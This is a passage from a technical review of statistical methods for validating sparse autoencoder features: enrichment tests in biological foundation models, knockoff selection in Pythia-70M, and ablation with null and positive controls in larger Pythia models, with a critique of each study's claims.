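A list of 20 genes excludes the gene at rank 21 and gives the first gene the same weight as the twentieth. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, used the running-sum test on all genes instead. They studied scGPT and a smaller model, scVI, with data from several hundred thousand immune cells.

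Their SAEs take in one vector for the whole cell, so a feature fires on cells and not on genes. To rank the genes, they measured how much the feature depends on each one:

1. Take the ten cells that activate the feature most.
2. For each of them, find the three most similar cells that don't activate it.
3. Replace the expression of one gene with its value in the similar cell, and record how much the feature's activation falls.
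4. Repeat this for every gene and average the results.

A gene's attribution score is the average fall in the feature's activation when the gene's value is replaced with its value in a nearest-neighbour cell. If $f(x)$ is the feature's activation on cell $x$, and $x^{(g)}$ is the same cell with gene $g$ replaced, each comparison contributes $f(x) - f(x^{(g)})$. A gene that is equally active in both cells scores zero, even if it is characteristic of their shared cell type. The scores therefore reflect how the activating cells differ from their nearest neighbours.

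Because the researchers changed the input and observed the feature, this supports a stronger claim than a list of strongly activating genes or of genes that differ between two groups of cells. Claye and colleagues also replaced genes cumulatively, starting with the highest attribution, and the feature's activation fell faster than when they used the ranking from an ordinary comparison of expression. This is partly to be expected, since they also computed attribution by replacing genes. Changing one gene at a time can also miss redundant genes. If either of two genes is enough to activate the feature, replacing only one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

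A full ranking isn't always better than a short list, because usually only a few genes affect a feature much and the order of the thousands with scores near zero means little. This is a good reason to use weighted steps.

Weighting matters for a pair of features that Claye and colleagues found in SAEs trained on two different datasets. The features' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, yet they shared none of their ten most important genes. One list contains six genes for metallothioneins, proteins that bind metals. The other contains only one, MT1M, though that gene ranks first. Fisher's test on the top ten would easily detect the family in the first list. In the second, it would count MT1M as a single hit and give it no more weight than the nine unrelated genes. The lists differ partly because the two datasets had only 250 of scGPT's input genes in common.

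### What the immunologist found

Claye and colleagues also built a viewer that shows a feature's most important genes in each of the ten cells, with a description of every gene. An immunologist used it to interpret 20 randomly chosen features and 20 neurons from each model, without knowing which were which. In both models, the immunologist could interpret more features than neurons, and the pathway test also gave more labels to features. The size of the difference is uncertain with only one expert and 20 items per group, but its direction is fairly credible because two very different methods gave the same result.

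Nearly half of the features had no clear interpretation. Claye and colleagues' four most detailed examples show how the two kinds of label differ.

| Feature | Expert's label | Pathway label |
|---|---|---|
| scGPT, C28 | Terminal differentiation of keratinized squamous epithelia | Keratinocyte differentiation |
| scGPT, C31 | Presentation of exogenous peptides by myeloid antigen-presenting cells | Antigen processing and presentation of exogenous peptide antigen |
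| scVI, C9 | Activated antigen-presenting cells | Positive regulation of canonical NF-kappaB signal transduction |
| scVI, C13 | Plasmacytoid dendritic cells | Positive regulation of immune response |

Both labels for C31 describe how cells display fragments of foreign proteins (antigens) to the immune system, but only the expert identifies which cells do it. For C9, the expert saw much of the same machinery and inferred from the other genes that the cells were activated, while the pathway label names one signalling route and doesn't mention antigens. The labels differ most for C13. The pathway label, "positive regulation of immune response", could describe many features of immune cells, whereas the expert recognised a rare cell type from a few transcription factors and effector molecules. The test could not have identified a cell type, because the Gene Ontology collection it used contains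 only processes. The expert's label is also uncertain, since some of C13's genes didn't fit it.

For C28, the two labels agree almost completely, and both refer to the outer layer of the skin. This is odd for a dataset of immune cells. Some cells may have been misclassified, or RNA from neighbouring skin cells may have contaminated the measurements. The shared label describes the genes correctly, but neither the expert's reading nor the test shows where the RNA came from.

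### Requiring a large effect as well

Kendiukhov also tested whether each feature was enriched for any of 56 cell types. In layer 7 of scGPT, 2,028 of the 2,048 features were enriched for at least one. Because 99% of features pass this test, passing it is weak evidence of what any particular feature means. With thousands of cells, as with very large token sets, even slight enrichment can be statistically significant.

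Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) address this by also setting a threshold for the size of the effect. In *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, they trained a language model on stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, and an SAE with 16,384 features on one of its layers. They tested in the opposite direction from Kendiukhov, starting with a set of protein sequences with a known function or location, such as 629 from the nucleolus (a structure in the cell nucleus), and looking for features that fire in more of these than in a comparison set.

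The p-value again comes from the hypergeometric distribution, in this case through a normal approximation. The size of the effect is the log odds ratio. If a feature fires in a share $p_1$ of the sequences in the set and a share $p_0$ of the comparison sequences, it is

$$\mathrm{LOR} = \log_2 \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Liu and colleagues kept a feature only if it met four conditions:

- a false discovery rate of at most 0.1%
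- a log odds ratio above 1, which means that the odds of firing more than double
- firing in at least 5% of the sequences in the set
- a peak within two positions of either end of the sequence in fewer than half of its firings, because the researchers had cut the sequences out of longer proteins and the cut itself might activate a feature.

Suppose a feature fires in half of the 100,000 comparison sequences and in 377 of the 629 from the nucleolus, or 60%. The p-value is about $7 \times 10^{-7}$, but the log odds ratio is only 0.58, so the feature fails. If only the p-value counted, the feature would probably have passed and been labeled "nucleolus", even though it also fires in half of the comparison sequences.

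The 5% minimum excludes the reverse case, in which a feature ranks high because it fired in very few sequences. The smallest set, from the nuclear pore complex, has 101 sequences. If a feature fired in two of them and in none of the 100,000 others, its log odds ratio would be about 12 and it would top the ranking. The normal approximation, which is useless for counts this small, would give a p-value below $10^{-400}$, while the exact probability is about one in a million.

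Filters on p-values and effect sizes don't correct for a poor comparison set, which serves the same purpose here as the background in Kendiukhov's test. The nucleolus sequences are human, but the 100,000 comparison sequences are a random sample from a database that covers many species. A feature that responds to something typical of human proteins could look specific to the nucleolus. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk in one analysis by using only features enriched for a single location, since a general human feature should be enriched for several. For proteins that activate genes, they had a better comparison set of 4,920 sequences that had shown no effect in the same laboratory experiment.

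They then trained the model to write sequences that activate the 30 most enriched features. A separate program that predicts where proteins go gave the nucleolus sequences an average score of 0.99 out of 1, against 0.17 for sequences targeting 30 random features. For P-bodies, another cell structure, the enriched features scored lower than random ones (0.05 against 0.27), though the random result varied widely between runs. The program was trained on the same proteins that defined the feature sets, so even the good results don't show that the new sequences would work in a cell. The results do suggest that most of the enriched feature sets capture patterns that the program associates with each location.

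### Gaps and overlaps in the gene sets

A feature with no enriched gene set may be noise, or it may represent something no database contains. Claye and colleagues found that 270 of the 1,200 genes they used with scGPT, and 5,113 of the 8,000 they used with scVI, belonged to no biological process in Gene Ontology. They say this biases interpretations towards what biologists already know, which they call a "streetlight effect".

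Missing entries also make well-studied genes more likely to look enriched. Suppose the background for a test is all 8,000 scVI genes, but a feature responds mainly to well-studied ones. If its top 20 genes were a random draw from the 2,887 with an entry, members of any given gene set would turn up 2.8 times as often as in a random draw from all 8,000. The feature could then be enriched for several processes it has nothing to do with.

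Kendiukhov examined what the unannotated features in four layers of Geneformer might represent. Only 2–3% of them fell into clusters of features with similar top genes. In some clusters, these were genes for ribosomal proteins or for assembling mitochondrial complexes, both well-studied groups that the databases should cover. The test may therefore have missed some known biology as well as unknown biology.

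Kendiukhov also grouped features that tend to fire together and found that 95–98.5% of the unannotated features shared a group with annotated ones. Kendiukhov points out that this result was nearly unavoidable. In layer 11, eight groups contain 99.3% of all features, so almost any feature would share a group with an annotated one.

Overlapping sets cause the opposite problem, since one finding can look like many. Geneformer's 43,241 annotated features have 336,067 enrichments, an average of nearly eight each. Many Gene Ontology terms are narrower or broader versions of each other, and Reactome describes much of the same biology. Such terms can be so interchangeable that Claye and colleagues' paper gives the pathway label of C28 as "keratinocyte differentiation" in one place and "skin development" in another. The Geneformer feature for DNA replication has enriched sets in all five databases,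 but these are not independent confirmations, because all five tests use the same 20 genes and the databases draw on much of the same research.

### Co-expression and random features

Genes in the same pathway tend to be active in the same cells. A model that learned only which genes are active together would therefore have features whose top genes share a pathway, and an enrichment test can't distinguish it from a model that learned how the pathway works. Kendiukhov's knockdown results fit the first kind of model.

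Co-expression also makes the p-values too small, as correlation within sets did in Goeman and Bühlmann's simulation. The problem is severe in Schuster's study, which compared expression values predicted by a model that represents each cell with only 20 numbers. These 20 numbers determine how the predictions for all 13,431 genes differ between cells, but one of the study's two tests treats the genes as independent observations.

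Running the same test on features that should have no meaning would show how much of an annotation rate comes from such effects, but Kendiukhov reports no comparison with random features or with genes matched for expression. The test doesn't seem to label everything, since only 3.7% of the few first-layer Geneformer features that persist through four to ten layers were annotated. But those features may be unusual in other ways, such as responding to nearly every gene. Claye and colleagues' comparison with neurons is more useful, because the neurons went through the same attribution and the same test and got fewer labels. Neurons aren't meaningless, though, so the comparison shows that SAE features match pathways better than neurons do, but not how often a match would arise by chance.

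Two controls would be easy to add to Kendiukhov's analysis. The first would replace each of a feature's 20 top genes with a random gene of similar average expression and repeat Fisher's test. If many of these lists were enriched too, the test's background would be wrong, or strongly expressed genes would have more entries in the databases. This control breaks up groups of co-expressed genes, so it can't measure how much they contribute to the enrichment. The second control would use random directions in Geneformer's first layer. It is stricter, as with logit weights, because it keeps those groups intact. The researcher could test the top 20 genes along each direction and compare the share of directions that had an enriched set with the 58.6% for SAE features.

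## Two experiments on Pythia: controlled selection and ablation

Kendiukhov's enrichment rates lack a control showing how many labels meaningless features would get. Knockoffs are a general statistical method for building such controls, and Enkhbayar (2025) used them in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* to look for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M. In 2026 another team ablated enriched features in two larger Pythia models and tested whether the models' predictions got worse in the way the labels implied.

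### Synthetic copies as controls

Enkhbayar recorded the activations of an SAE with 32,768 features on 4,096 film-review sentences, each rated positive or negative, and kept the 512 features with the highest average activation. The simplest way to find the informative ones, testing each feature's correlation with the ratings and correcting for multiple testing, can select uninformative features because features also correlate with each other. A feature for the word "film" could look informative merely because reviewers often write "brilliant film", so it tends to fire in the same sentences as a feature for praise.

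Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, address this by giving each feature a knockoff. This is a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features as the original but carries no extra information about the outcome. For a feature $X$ that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1, and that is independent of the other features, a valid copy is

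$$\tilde X = (1-s)\,X + \sqrt{2s-s^2}\;U$$

where $U$ is Gaussian noise and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1. The copy has the same distribution as the original and a correlation of $1-s$ with it. A matrix version of the formula handles correlated features. Shuffling a feature's activations among the sentences would be simpler, but it would destroy the correlations between features, just as shuffling tokens does in an enrichment test.

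The selection then takes four steps:

1. Generate a copy of each of the 512 features from the activations alone, without looking at the ratings.
2. Train one classifier to predict the rating from all 1,024 columns. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
3. For each feature, subtract the size of the copy's weight from the size of the original's: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
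4. Select every feature whose $W_j$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. If $N_+(t)$ features have a $W_j$ of at least $t$, and $N_-(t)$ features have one of $-t$ or lower, then $\tau$ is the lowest positive $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

where $q$ is the target false discovery rate.

If a feature adds no information about the rating beyond what the other 511 provide, the classifier is as likely to favor its copy as the feature itself, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many such features have $W_j \ge t$.

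With a target of 10%, the threshold was 0.158, which selected 129 of the 512 features. Enkhbayar doesn't say how many features lay at or below −0.158, but barring ties it must have been 11, because 12 would have put the estimate above the target and 10 would have allowed a lower threshold. With 11, the estimate is (1 + 11)/129, or 9.3%. If none of the features carried information about sentiment and the copies were valid, the two counts should have been about equal, so 129 against 11 is good evidence that many of the features do carry it.

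Enkhbayar puts more weight on the gap between selected and rejected features, but any list that is sorted and then cut will show a gap. The average $W$ of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of $W$ among the rest, and the group averages differ by 1.79 standard deviations. Splitting 512 random draws from a normal distribution into the top quarter and the rest would give a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations.

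### Reading the list of 129

Candès and colleagues guarantee a limit on the average share of false positives over many repetitions of a study, not on the share in any one list. If nine out of ten studies produced perfect lists and the tenth produced only flukes, the average would be 10%. Enkhbayar therefore goes too far in saying that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". Even with perfect copies, this particular list could be worse than the target, because each useless feature with a large $W$ is equally likely to land on the positive or negative side. If 11 landed on the negative side, the number on the positive side could easily be anything from 4 to 20, or 3% to 16% of the list.

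The paper's other main claim is that 75% of the examined features represent noise or spurious correlations. The results don't establish this, because the procedure tests whether a feature adds information given all the others. Suppose two features fired on the same words of praise. Either would predict the rating very well, but neither would add anything to the other, so the procedure would count both as useless. Such overlap is likely because SAEs often have several features for related things, such as the three features for Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' model.

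The procedure may also miss features that do add information. Enkhbayar used the same $s$ for all 512 features. The copies are valid only if $s$ is at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, and that eigenvalue is close to zero if some combination of the features hardly varies. If $s$ were 0.02, a feature with variance 1 would have a correlation of 0.98 with its copy, and the classifier could hardly distinguish them. Candès and colleagues warn that this construction has very low power when there are many features. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014), which introduced the method, offers no theory of how many real effects it misses. Enkhbayar doesn't report $s$, but it was probably not as small as 0.02, since the procedure selected 129 features.

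Features with strongly negative $W$ need no special explanation either. Useless features should have a negative $W$ half the time, and the method uses these negative values to estimate the number of flukes. Enkhbayar nevertheless calls the strongly negative features "actively misleading" and suggests that they capture spurious relationships.

A selected feature adds information to the other 511, but it might add nothing if the classifier also had the 32,256 features that Enkhbayar left out. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method doesn't explain what the features represent. For example, a feature that fires on "masterpiece" and one that fires on the name of a popular director could both be selected. Enkhbayar also acknowledges that a statistical association with the rating need not be causal.

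### Gaussian copies of features that are mostly zero

The 10% target holds only if the copies are valid, and their validity is the weakest part of the study. Enkhbayar lists not having to assume normality as one of the method's advantages, but generated the copies as if the activations were Gaussian. SAE activations are never negative and are mostly zero. Feature 26371, which has the third-highest $W$, is active on only 5.2% of the inputs. A Gaussian copy of it would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative. The original and the copy would therefore look very different even if neither were related to sentiment, and $W$ would no longer be equally likely to be positive or negative in that case.

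It is hard to say how much this matters. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the error in the assumed distribution of each feature given the others. Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, show that the guarantee can fail even in very simple settings if the approximation is too crude. But *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to comments on the use of knockoffs in genetics, reports that they are usually quite robust in practice, and notes that full interchangeability of originals and copies is a much stronger condition than a low false discovery rate for one particular statistic. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) also gives conditions under which Gaussian copies still work in the limit of large samples.

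The 10% may therefore be roughly right, but it is not guaranteed for these features. One could test it by inventing ratings that depend on 50 known features, running the procedure many times, and counting how often it selects any of the other 462. Because the test would use the real activations, it would reveal any harm from the Gaussian copies.

The reported accuracy of 77.4% doesn't show that the features carry real signal, because the classifier was tested on the same sentences it was trained on. Enkhbayar takes the margin over 50% as a sign of real signal, but an unpenalised linear classifier with 1,024 columns of random numbers would get about 72% of 4,096 random ratings right on its own training data. With 129 columns, it would get about 57%. The penalty would lower both figures. It is unclear which is the right comparison, because the main text attributes the 77.4% to a classifier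 with all the features and their copies, while a figure caption attributes it to one with only the selected features. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would have avoided the problem.

### Enriched next tokens and empty controls

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) examines whether the model's predictions depend on a feature in the way its label suggests, a question that knockoffs leave open. Null controls are candidates known to be empty, which a good test should reject. The paper's clearest example comes from physics, where researchers may accept a simplified model of a system if its variables predict their own future. A model that sets everything to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems.

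For the SAE experiment, the researchers used two models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and trained two SAEs on each. The SAEs for the smaller model read layers 4 and 8, and those for the larger one read layers 8 and 16. All four had either 6,144 or 8,192 features, with 32 active at a time. The researchers used 60% of 1,200 Wikipedia passages to train the SAEs, another 20% to choose the labels, and the last 20% for ablation. A label that fitted only the passages used to choose it would therefore be unlikely to pass the ablation test.

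A feature's label was a single token, the one whose frequency as the next token rose most when the feature fired. The enrichment of token $t$ for feature $f$ is the ratio

$$E_f(t) = \frac{P(\text{next token is } t \mid f \text{ fires})}{P(\text{next token is } t)}$$

and a feature passed if its highest ratio was above 4. This test differs from Bloom and Lin's in almost every respect. It has no ranking, running sum or p-value, and the researchers didn't choose the tokens beforehand. The ratio can also be high when the label seldom fits. If a token makes up 0.1% of the text and follows 5% of a feature's firings, its enrichment is 50, but some other token follows the remaining 95%.

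Bayes' rule turns the ratio around:

$$E_f(t) = \frac{P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{next token is } t)}{P(f \text{ fires})} \le \frac{1}{P(f \text{ fires})}$$

If a feature fires before every occurrence of a token, the numerator is 1 and the ratio depends only on how often the feature fires, so a token that occurs three times can produce the same ratio as one that occurs 3,000 times. In an early attempt, the top tokens of the twelve "most selective" features occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text. The researchers then required at least 60 occurrences. In each SAE, between 605 and 1,453 features passed the threshold of 4, and the researchers took the 150 with the highest ratios.

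They also gave the test four null controls per SAE:

- a random direction
- the direction of the most enriched feature with its coordinates scrambled
- the same direction, unscrambled, with added noise
- the SAE feature that fired least often without being completely silent.

All 16 failed, with ratios of at most 1.2, but the researchers say these controls test little. Even the noisy version of the best feature scored 1.0 to 1.2, while the original scored 137 to 187.

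The inequality suggests why. The three artificial directions counted as firing wherever the activations had a positive component along them, which can easily happen on half of all tokens. A direction that fires that often can't have a ratio above 2, so it can't pass. An SAE with 6,144 features and 32 active at a time has an average firing rate of 0.5%, so a harder control would count a random direction as firing only on its top 0.5% of tokens. Some of these directions might well pass, since the strongest examples for random directions in BERT shared a pattern as often as those for neurons.

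### The ablation test

To test a label, the researchers subtracted the feature's contribution from the model's activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. The usual measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If ablation halves that probability, the loss rises by 0.69. Let $\Delta L_C$ be the average rise at positions where the next token is the labelled one, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the average rise at all others. The score is

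$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

where SE is the standard error, calculated from the differences between passages. Ablation supported a label if $S_f$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. With a difference of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.1, for example, the score would be 3 and the label would pass. Since the standard error shrinks as a token becomes more common, a small effect can pass for a frequent token while a larger one fails for a rare token.

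The researchers also tested each feature's label on three matched controls, which were features from the same SAE with similar firing rates and activation strengths but different labels. They dropped 191 features whose labelled token was too rare in the last part of the text and four that had no suitable match, which left 405. Ablation supported the labels of 183 of these (45%), compared with 0.5% for the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the 45% is wide, from 29% to 58%, because many features shared a label and so were not independent.

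| SAE | Features | Supported | Matched controls supported | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |

The 0.5% is low partly because the researchers required most of a feature's three controls to pass. When they used only the first control for each feature, about 2% passed, close to the 2.5% expected by chance with a cut-off of 1.96. The difference between 2% and 45% is still far too large to be due to chance.

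The meaning of this difference is less certain. Enriched features, by definition, fire before the labelled token far more often than usual. The matched controls fire equally often overall, but mostly at other positions, so removing them would seldom change the model's activations just before that token. The comparison therefore shows that a feature affects predictions where it fires, but not that it specifically supports the labelled token. The ablations in Geneformer had the same weakness. Liu and Deng used a stricter control, comparing features with others of matched size that were active at the same position.

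### Why 45% is not an error rate

The test can miss a real effect, so the 55% of enriched features whose labels failed it may not all have wrong labels. The researchers used positive controls to find out how often such misses happen. For each labelled token, they computed the gradient of its logit, which is the direction in the model's activations that most affects the token's score. Removing this direction should hurt the prediction of that token more than other predictions.

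In the two SAEs from Pythia-160M, ablating a positive-control direction always hurt the target predictions more than other predictions, and the test detected 90% of these directions. In layer 8 of Pythia-410M, ablation hurt other predictions more in 93% of cases. The researchers accepted the positive controls only for SAEs where this happened in fewer than 10% of cases, which excluded both SAEs from the larger model. In Pythia-160M alone, ablation supported 40% of the labels.

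The 40% can't be corrected by dividing it by the 90%, because the test probably detects less than 90% of real features. A gradient direction is likely to affect its token more strongly than an ordinary feature does, and the researchers estimated the gradients on the same passages they used for the test. The average also hides a large difference between layers, with 24% support in layer 4 and 54% in layer 8. Later layers may compensate more easily for an early loss, or early features may affect the output less directly.

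Another part of the shortfall is specific to removal, because the model may do without a feature if another one supplies the same information. The researchers therefore also activated each feature where it was normally inactive and checked whether the labelled token became easier to predict. This test supported 65% of the 405 labels, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. In total, 70% of the labels passed at least one of the two tests. But the researchers had not planned the second test in advance and ran no matched controls for it, so some of the 65% could have passed because of effects that many other features would also have.

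If all 191 dropped features counted as unsupported, the overall figure would be 31%. That would be too harsh, because the label tokens of 141 of them never occurred in the last part of the text. For 118 features, the label was the same token, the "send" in "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the passages used for choosing labels, all in one Wikipedia article, and never in the passages used for ablation. Such a label describes the sample more than the feature, and enrichment on other articles would probably have produced a different token.

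The researchers tested only the 150 most enriched features in each SAE, so the 45% doesn't describe every feature above the threshold of 4. Support was higher among the most enriched of these, at 55% for the top 10, so features that barely pass the threshold may be supported less often.

The exact figure also depends on decisions the team made after seeing results. They had fixed a plan on 1 September 2026, and their first run gave 46% for the enriched features and 7% for the controls. They then made seven changes, including switching the label from the token on which the feature fired to the next token, and subtracting only the feature's own contribution instead of everything along its direction. The gap grew from 39 percentage points in the first run to 45 in the last, and was positive in all four SAEs both times. The finding that enrichment predicts an effect is therefore much more reliable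 than any estimate of how often it does so.

### Labels drawn from outputs

In this study, both the label and the test concerned the next token. Most dashboard labels come from activating examples, so there is less reason to expect them to predict a feature's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how large the mismatch between labels and effects is. They forced a feature to several high activations while the model wrote short texts, and did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge then had to pick the set of texts that fitted the first feature's label, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows how often the judge was right for labels from different sources. "Amplification" labels come from the tokens whose logits changed most when the feature was forced to high activations.

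| Features | Activating examples | Logit weights | Amplification | All three labels, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, Gemma-2 2B, residual stream | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| SAE, Gemma-2 2B, MLP layers | 35.1% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 49.9% |
| SAE, Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream | 71.8% | 64.2% | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MLP layers | 36.9% | 45.8% | 43.8% | 44.6% |

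For SAEs on Gemma-2's MLP layers, which process each token separately, labels from activating examples were hardly better than guessing, given a margin of error of about two percentage points. A reader would learn almost nothing from such a label about what the feature makes the model write.

For the SAEs on Llama's residual stream, labels from activating examples did clearly better on this test than labels from logit weights and about as well as labels from amplification. This is an exception to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' summary that labels from outputs beat labels from activating examples for all models and feature types. The exception would fit Liu and Deng's finding that Llama's early features seldom promote a coherent group of tokens, which leaves a labelling model with little to describe.

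Output-based labels, by contrast, are weak at predicting when a feature fires. For Gemma-2's MLP layers, 20.9% of the labels from logit weights passed the test of this, compared with 50.4% of those from activating examples. (A label fails if the feature doesn't fire on any of the ten test sentences, so a score below 50% isn't worse than chance.) Output-based methods also depend on the model's vocabulary, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a list of tokens can't easily describe a feature that responds to a token's position in the text.

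### What ablation adds to a dashboard or a set test

Forcing a feature to a high activation shows what it can make a model write, while ablating it shows what it contributes to predictions in ordinary text at its natural activation strengths. Neither a dashboard nor a set test measures that contribution, and a feature can do well on both without affecting the model's predictions.

Ablation can't replace either method, because someone has to propose the label first. It also can't be used to study the occurrences a feature misses, because removing a feature where it is inactive changes nothing. If ablation has no effect, the label could be wrong, or the model might have another source of the same information.

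The test becomes more informative with a better comparison than "all other tokens". A researcher could take two competing sets, $A$ and $B$, and calculate

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_A - \Delta L_B}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_A - \Delta L_B\right]}$$

For feature 18006 in GPT-2 small, which promotes past forms of verbs, $A$ could be past-tense forms such as "began" and "saw", and $B$ could be participles such as "begun" and "seen". If ablation made only $A$ harder to predict, that would support the label "past-tense verbs" in a way that neither the dashboard nor the enrichment score can. For feature 2896, $A$ could be boys' names, and $B$ could be words such as "Mr" and "businessman". If ablation made both sets harder to predict by similar amounts, that would mean that the wider association with men still affects the predictions after GPT-2's last four layers, and that the label "boys' names"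 is too narrow.
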